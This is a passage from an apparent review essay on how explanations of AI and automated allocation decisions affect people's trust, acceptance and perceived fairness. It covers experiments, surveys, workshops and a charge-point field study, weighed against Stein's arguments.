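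Everyone saw a full table of the votes. One group saw nothing else, and the other two also saw up to three reasons why the winner deserved to win. Other workers had written the reasons for one of these groups, and a program had generated them for the other. The program compares the winner with its rivals on six measures from voting theory, such as first-place votes, last-place votes and head-to-head contests. It discards any measure where a rival does better, and presents those where the winner's lead is largest.

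Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, their satisfaction and their acceptance, meaning whether they thought the winner had been "rightfully elected". Acceptance in this sense is a judgement about legitimacy, somewhat narrower than willingness to go along with a decision. Both kinds of explanation raised both ratings, closing between 13 and 22 per cent of the gap between the average score without an explanation and a perfect 5. From a starting score of 3, that would be a gain of about 0.3 to 0.4 points. The gains were larger among people whose last choice had won. The program's explanations did as well as the human ones, and only the program's significantly reduced the share of participants who thought another brand should have won.

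Suryanarayana and colleagues weakened these results by discarding the answers of anyone who said they were satisfied about missing the top bonus. An explanation could have influenced whether people said this, so the exclusions may have distorted the comparison between groups.

For Stein's purposes, the experiment supports the conclusion of the trust argument better than its premises. Explanations raised acceptance in this narrow sense, but the researchers did not measure trust or test whether anyone understood the reasons.

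Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, did measure trust, and their results are less encouraging. They asked 929 adults in Germany to try an AI system that supposedly allocated work tasks, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places among each participant and 40 fictitious people. Participants entered their preferences in each of the four scenarios. They got what they wanted in two and an alternative in the other two.

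The researchers also randomly varied how much participants learned about the system. One group saw a blank screen. Another read a short account of the factors the AI had used, such as experience, preferred working style and the number of open positions. The third got a description of the optimisation algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's combined preferences. Esch and colleagues expected the short account to work best, especially for people who had lost out.

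Getting the preferred option raised trust by 0.65 points and acceptance by 0.69 on five-point scales. It raised the perceived fairness of the result by 1.44 points and that of the procedure by 0.83, although the procedure was the same whether or not people got the option they preferred. People also gave higher ratings when they thought of a task as more mechanical than human, but this effect was much smaller.

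The amount of explanation made no overall difference to any of the ratings. The researchers tested this with Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models predict the data. For acceptance, the data were roughly 300 times as likely under a model without an effect of transparency as under a model with one. This figure probably overstates the certainty, because a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the analyst considers plausible beforehand, and broad default settings like those the researchers used tend to favour the model with no effect. There was also no sign that explanations were more helpful to the people who lost out than to those who won.

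Transparency did matter in one case, when people with a bad result were given the technical explanation. It strengthened the link between seeing a task as mechanical and thinking the result fair. The researchers had not predicted this, and it needs confirming.

The experiment counts against the idea that more information makes people trust a system. It counts less clearly against Stein's premise that understanding makes people trust it, because the researchers did not check whether the longer explanations improved anyone's understanding. Many participants may have learned little from a diagram of a neural network. The results are also compatible with his premise that people accept only what they trust, since ratings of trust and acceptance both rose when people got the decision they wanted. But getting that decision could have raised both ratings directly.

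### Reasons about the individual case

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, got a much more favourable result with a different kind of explanation. They showed 4,250 people in Germany official decisions about an asylum seeker's transfer, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. For half the participants, a human official had signed the decision, and the rest read in the letter that it was fully automated.

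The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare scenario, every version told a mother that the authority had no place for her child in a bilingual centre. The barest version gave no reason, and another said only that allocation followed the "applicable regulations". A third stated the general rule, which took account of capacity, distance from home and the desired starting date. The last two stated this rule and added a reason specific to her case. One said that the centres she had named were full, and the other that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

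Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two. Compared with no reasons, the letters raised the average by these amounts:

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Rule and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
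| Rule and the cause of the result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

People generally thought human decisions were fairer than automated ones. The gap was more than 0.47 points when the letter gave no reasons or only general ones, and shrank to about 0.2 points when it gave reasons specific to the individual case.

Some of the disagreement with Esch and colleagues probably comes from the type of explanation. Their texts described how the system worked, and participants read them before learning the result. Winners and losers read the same text, so it could not explain why a particular person had lost. The best letters in Henning and Langenbach's experiment came with the decision and gave a reason for it. The voting experiment fits this pattern. Its participants could see all the votes even without an explanation, so the reasons served more to justify the result than to provide new information.

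This cannot be the whole explanation, because the letter with only a general rule resembles the short account in the 929-person study, yet it raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions by about half a point. The studies also differ in that people in the 929-person study received the results themselves, though only in a game, whereas Henning and Langenbach's participants read about somebody else. A personal win or loss may outweigh any effect of an explanation. The choice of measure matters too, since Henning and Langenbach asked about fairness and not about trust or acceptance, but it does not resolve the conflict, because the 929-person study also asked about fairness and found no effect of transparency on it.

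Contrastive explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, have no clear advantage in these data. Across the three scenarios, they did about as well as explanations that stated the cause, but in the daycare scenario they did significantly worse. The mother may have felt blamed for not looking further afield. Kittley-Davies and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people understood a system better when told why it had acted than when told why it had not. A driver who asks "why not me?" may therefore be helped more by learning the cause, for example that both slots went to higher bidders, than by learning what bid would have won.

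Henning and Langenbach cite research in which people are more likely to comply with decisions if they think the procedure is fair. If that holds for AI, explanations could increase acceptance by making decisions seem fair, whether or not they increase trust in the system. That would support Stein's conclusion but leave his argument for it in doubt.

### Reasons that work without informing

Mentioning "applicable regulations" gave applicants no information about why they had been turned down, but it still raised the perceived fairness of both human and automated decisions. For human decisions in the university scenario, it raised perceived fairness about as much as giving reasons specific to the applicant. Evidently, an explanation can make people think better of a decision even if they learn nothing from it.

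The voting experiment raises a related problem. Suryanarayana and colleagues used two of their sets of ballots twice, with a different winner each time. For each set, one winner had the most first-place votes and the second led on the remaining five measures. The program produced accurate reasons for both winners, because it searches only for measures that favour the winner it is given. Explanations improved ratings most for the winners who did not have the most first-place votes, the results voters would be most likely to question.

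Both findings weaken the link between understanding and acceptance in Stein's trust argument, and they matter even more for his oversight argument. A charging operator could tell Carl that it had followed the rules, or choose whichever measure of fairness made his result look best. Carl might then be more willing to accept going without a charge, but he would be no better able to find out whether the operator had made a mistake.

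## What people say they want to know: interviews, workshops and field studies

In the experiments, researchers chose what to explain and measured how people reacted. Interviews, surveys and workshops can reveal what people would have asked. Stein has co-authored such work on a scheme to ration carbon emissions and on the AI agents that people imagine for themselves. None of that work tested an explanation of an allocation, but a Dutch team showed drivers a charge point that displayed explanations on its screen.

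### A rule with nothing hidden

Personal carbon allowances are a British policy idea from the 1990s. Everyone would get the same allowance to spend on travel and household energy, and could sell what they didn't use. The idea stalled over doubts about public support and technology. Researchers at Nottingham, Southampton and other universities later revived it as the Citizen Carbon Budget, an app they designed to provoke debate about the policy. According to the project's web page, Horizon's *The Citizen Carbon Budget*, the researchers planned to include personalised AI recommendations, but the app they gave to the public contained no AI.

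*Like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic* (Reyes-Cruz, Craigon and colleagues, 2024) reports two small studies. In March 2023, four people from industry, a charity and policymaking, all from the project's partner organisations, discussed the idea online for three hours. That summer, twelve members of the public used the app for a month. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists and an earlier survey, accepted the first to come forward while balancing the numbers of men and women, and paid them up to £100. They interviewed all twelve beforehand and eleven afterwards, then identified themes in the transcripts.

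The app gave everyone a monthly allowance of 1,083 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on the UK average. Users typed in their meals, journeys and meter readings, and the app subtracted the estimated emissions from this allowance. It also linked to the sources of its figures.

This is a useful test case for Stein because the allocation rule is so simple. Everyone got 1,083 kg, so there was no forecast, rival bid or complicated algorithm to explain. People understood the rule but still thought it unfair. A single parent could not afford a more economical car, and worried about people whose health problems force them to use more energy. Another participant had to drive because their working day started too early and finished too late for public transport. An explanation of their own allowances could only have repeated the rule they already understood.

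Explaining why the designers chose equal shares might have helped a little. In the original proposal, people on low incomes, who usually emit less, could sell their spare allowance to people who emit more. The app left out trading, which removed one of the arguments for treating everyone equally. Purpose-oriented transparency would presumably cover reasons like these. But some people objected to having a carbon budget at all. The charity's representative compared it to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic, because it moved responsibility onto individuals who could not make change on the necessary scale. Four of the twelve app users made similar points. Others feared that the government would monitor or punish them.

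One complaint does support the oversight argument. A participant with solar panels had drawn about 7 units of electricity from the grid and sent back at least 50, but the app counted only the electricity drawn. Because the participant could see what went into the calculation, they could identify what was missing. Fixing the problem would have required changing the calculation as well as explaining it.

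None of the twelve participants knew their emissions at the start, and one cut down on beef after seeing that a portion produced 2.88 kg of emissions, compared with 0.54 kg for fish. But the app also gave some users the wrong idea. Almost everyone finished far below the budget, partly because it was summer, the allowance was generous and the app listed only a few foods. Some could not enter their energy use because they had no access to a meter. The running total, like the coloured dots in the image-alignment app, was easy to mistake for a measure of something else, and one participant suspected that the result gave "a false impression of how environmentally friendly I am".

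### Who runs the scheme and who holds the data

Dowthwaite, Reyes-Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *Technology for Environmental Policy*, asked 300 people in the UK about a hypothetical version of the app. They recruited participants in March and April 2023 through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. Most questions used rating scales, and two optional questions asked people to say in their own words what would make them trust or distrust the app.

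Only 21 per cent of respondents felt positive about an equal allowance for every household, and 55 per cent felt negative. By contrast, 72 per cent liked the idea of basing it on household circumstances such as disability, poor housing or extra travel needs. When asked what would help them feel that their budget was fair, 69 per cent gave a high rating to detailed information about why they had received it, but only 35 per cent gave a high rating to comparing their budget with other people's.

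This differs from the rent-division study, where seeing other people's outcomes made the result seem fair. Here, a comparison might reveal that a neighbour had a larger allowance because of an illness. A tailored allowance would also need more data from everyone, which people were wary of. 49 per cent were comfortable with a system that calculated the budget automatically from factors such as household size, and 27 per cent with their bank uploading estimates of the emissions from their purchases.

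The survey also listed things that might help people trust the app. These are the shares who rated each one 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("a great deal"):

| Being able to... | Share |
|---|---|
| Delete their data at any time | 79% |
| Choose who receives their data | 78% |
| Control which data the app stores, and why | 77% |
| Opt in and out of features | 70% |
| Get extra information about anything unclear | 67% |
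| Find out how the app calculates their budget | 66% |
| Trust the developer | 64% |
| Find out where the carbon figures come from | 62% |
| Ask why the app makes a recommendation | 58% |

People wanted explanations, but they rated control over their data higher. The gap is modest, and the ratings don't show what anyone would give up for either, since people could agree with every item without having to choose between them.

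People asked who would have access to their data and who would profit from it. Some suspected that companies would sell the data or use the app for advertising, and others wanted assurance that large firms would have to meet the same standards as individuals. A few rejected the whole idea, and one called it a "stealth taxation tool".

Trust also varied greatly with the organisation involved. Of the respondents, 53 per cent had a high level of trust in scientists and researchers, compared with 14 per cent for big technology companies and 13 per cent for the UK government. Dowthwaite and colleagues conclude that people distrust whoever runs the scheme and not the app itself. This conclusion is slightly oversimplified, because some respondents said they distrusted apps in general, and many of the written answers were too short to interpret.

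Even so, the result complicates Stein's trust argument, because people can learn from an operator's explanation only if they already believe the operator. The government's account of how it uses the data will probably not reassure someone who thinks the government wants the app for surveillance. An independent auditor or one of the non-profit data trusts that Stein and his colleagues suggested to Parliament might be more credible, though the survey did not ask about either.

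### Imagining a personal agent

The three workshops that Schneiders and colleagues look back on dealt with personal agents more directly. The first two took place on 5 December 2024 and 15 January 2025, according to *AI Otherwise*, CCAIS's workbook of their results. The participants, who included students, priests, journalists and retirees, used materials such as Lego, Play-Doh and scrap paper to build models of the agents they would like to have in 2035. They also completed stories that began with the agent doing something extraordinary or something awful. In the third workshop, on 30 January 2025, officials, AI experts and people from industry and charities judged when the agents might become feasible and what they would require.

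Most of the agents were companions, carers or household helpers, and none of those in the workbook divides a scarce resource among competing people. The workshops therefore reveal little about how someone like Carl would want an operator to explain a refusal, but they did raise questions that would apply to his personal agent. One participant thought a company would earn its clients' trust by telling them how it treats and stores their data. CCAIS reports that the experts asked who would decide what counts as a fact for a fact-checking agent, and who would be at fault if an agent hurt someone. As with the carbon budget, people wanted to know who was in charge at least as much as how the technology worked.

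Schneiders and colleagues found it hard to keep the public involved. Each workshop had new participants, which brought in more views, but the people who built the models were not there when experts discussed them. The researchers also ask how participants can benefit beyond an Amazon voucher. Stein's design would require more from citizens, because its continuous feedback loop depends on people responding long after a system comes into use.

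The researchers also had trouble finding a shared language with participants, as anyone who writes an explanation will. Suppose Carl reads that "your agent was outbid". A computer scientist would take "agent" to mean software, but Carl might picture a person who had negotiated badly for him. Everyday words can mislead too. In the carbon survey, some people took "budgeting" to imply deprivation and a loss of control. Experts also decide which facts to include, and can steer readers much as the researchers feared their introduction to AI had steered the participants. Schneiders and colleagues sensibly recommend that researchers stay aware of their own biases, but to find out whether a retiree has understood an explanation, experts would have to ask the retiree to say what it meant.

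Turning what people imagined into systems that someone could build remained difficult. The public workshops produced 14 models, and the experts found that some obstacles lay outside the agents, such as the infrastructure that flying agents would need. Schneiders and colleagues suggest following up each idea with a feasibility study, a prototype and more feedback, but they don't report a working system based on any of the models. The explanations people want can also be difficult to provide. For example, an agent could tell its owner which companies had received their data only if its developers had made it keep a record.

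### Explanations at the charge point

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions in transparent urban AI*, studied a case much closer to Stein's. Amsterdam has public charge points that charge cars faster when solar power is available and slower when demand on the grid is high. The city, a research institute for vehicle charging and a design agency wanted to make these decisions visible. Their prototype was a full-size cardboard charge point with a tablet on top. The tablet listed the rules that affected charging speed, such as priority for shared cars, and finally showed a receipt that recorded any changes during the session.

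The researchers set up the prototype beside a fast-charging station and invited nine drivers to try it over two days. They told the drivers only that it was a "smart" charge point whose speed depended on several factors. The drivers thought aloud as they used it and then gave interviews. Alfrink and colleagues compared their reactions with the project's documents, which set out its members' aims.

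The project's members believed that truthful information would let drivers judge whether the system was fair, and that this would help the public accept it. Their reasoning is close to Stein's acceptance argument. But most drivers cared little about how the system made its decisions. They usually saw charging in the city as a bonus while they ran an errand, and the extra information got in the way. "I just want to charge," one said. Another was curious about how the system worked but would rather have read about it afterwards.

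The language problem came up here as well, because the first version of the screen gave the charging speed in amperes, which meant little to the drivers. The designers switched to kilowatts, which at least let people estimate how much energy they would get. But one driver had asked for something simpler, the current battery percentage and the time left until it was full.

Drivers reacted strongly to the priority for shared cars. Some accepted it as good for the environment, although none of them drove a shared car. Others asked what counted as a shared car and who decided. One Amsterdam resident felt punished by the rule and feared that local politicians would take it further. This driver had learned from the screen about a policy they disliked, which may have reduced their acceptance but made them better able to challenge the policy.

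The design agency wanted drivers to judge the rules and the weight given to each, so it deliberately avoided explaining fairness by "comparing your treatment to that of fellow chargers". But the rule that bothered people most was the one that put other drivers ahead of them. This suggests that people care about contrastive questions even when designers would prefer to discuss general principles.

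Many drivers also mistook the explanations for buttons. They expected to be able to choose a cheaper or faster charge, or to give way to a shared car when they weren't in a hurry. One driver saw no point in having the information after realising that the system decided everything. Most said they would look for another charge point if they disagreed with a decision, and hardly anyone thought of trying to change the rules. Alfrink and colleagues conclude that transparency should be part of a debate between experts and citizens, with ways for people to object.

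Stein and Yazdanpanah already require such feedback alongside explanations, and the drivers' reactions support combining the two. Those reactions don't show how much control each person should have. One driver thought individuals should not get to choose between the collective interest and their own convenience.

### Wanting an explanation and being changed by one

The drivers' impatience seems to conflict with the survey, where most people wanted detailed reasons for their carbon budget. The stakes may explain some of the difference, since a limit on heating and travel would matter more than a slow charge during a shopping trip. It is also easier to ask for detail in a survey than to read it at a charger. UK government research on promoting smart charging at home, based on 30 interviews and six focus groups, similarly found that people liked simple explanations of tariffs. Most were content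 to know that safeguards existed without reading long reassurances about them. An operator could meet both wishes by showing a short reason at the charger and keeping the details available for later.

These studies are good at finding questions that designers might not have thought to answer, such as who decides what counts as a shared car. But with nine drivers or twelve app users, they can't show how common each question is. The survey had enough respondents to compare how popular different answers were, but most of those answers came from a list the researchers had written, and the respondents had never used the app they were asked about.

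These studies also cannot show how much an explanation changes trust. Alfrink and colleagues suspect that the explanation lowered some drivers' trust, but they had no comparison group, and their charge point was made of cardboard, so no driver could end up with a slower charge. To measure the effect, researchers would have to answer the questions these studies uncovered for one group of drivers but not for another, then compare the groups' trust after a real charging decision had gone against them.
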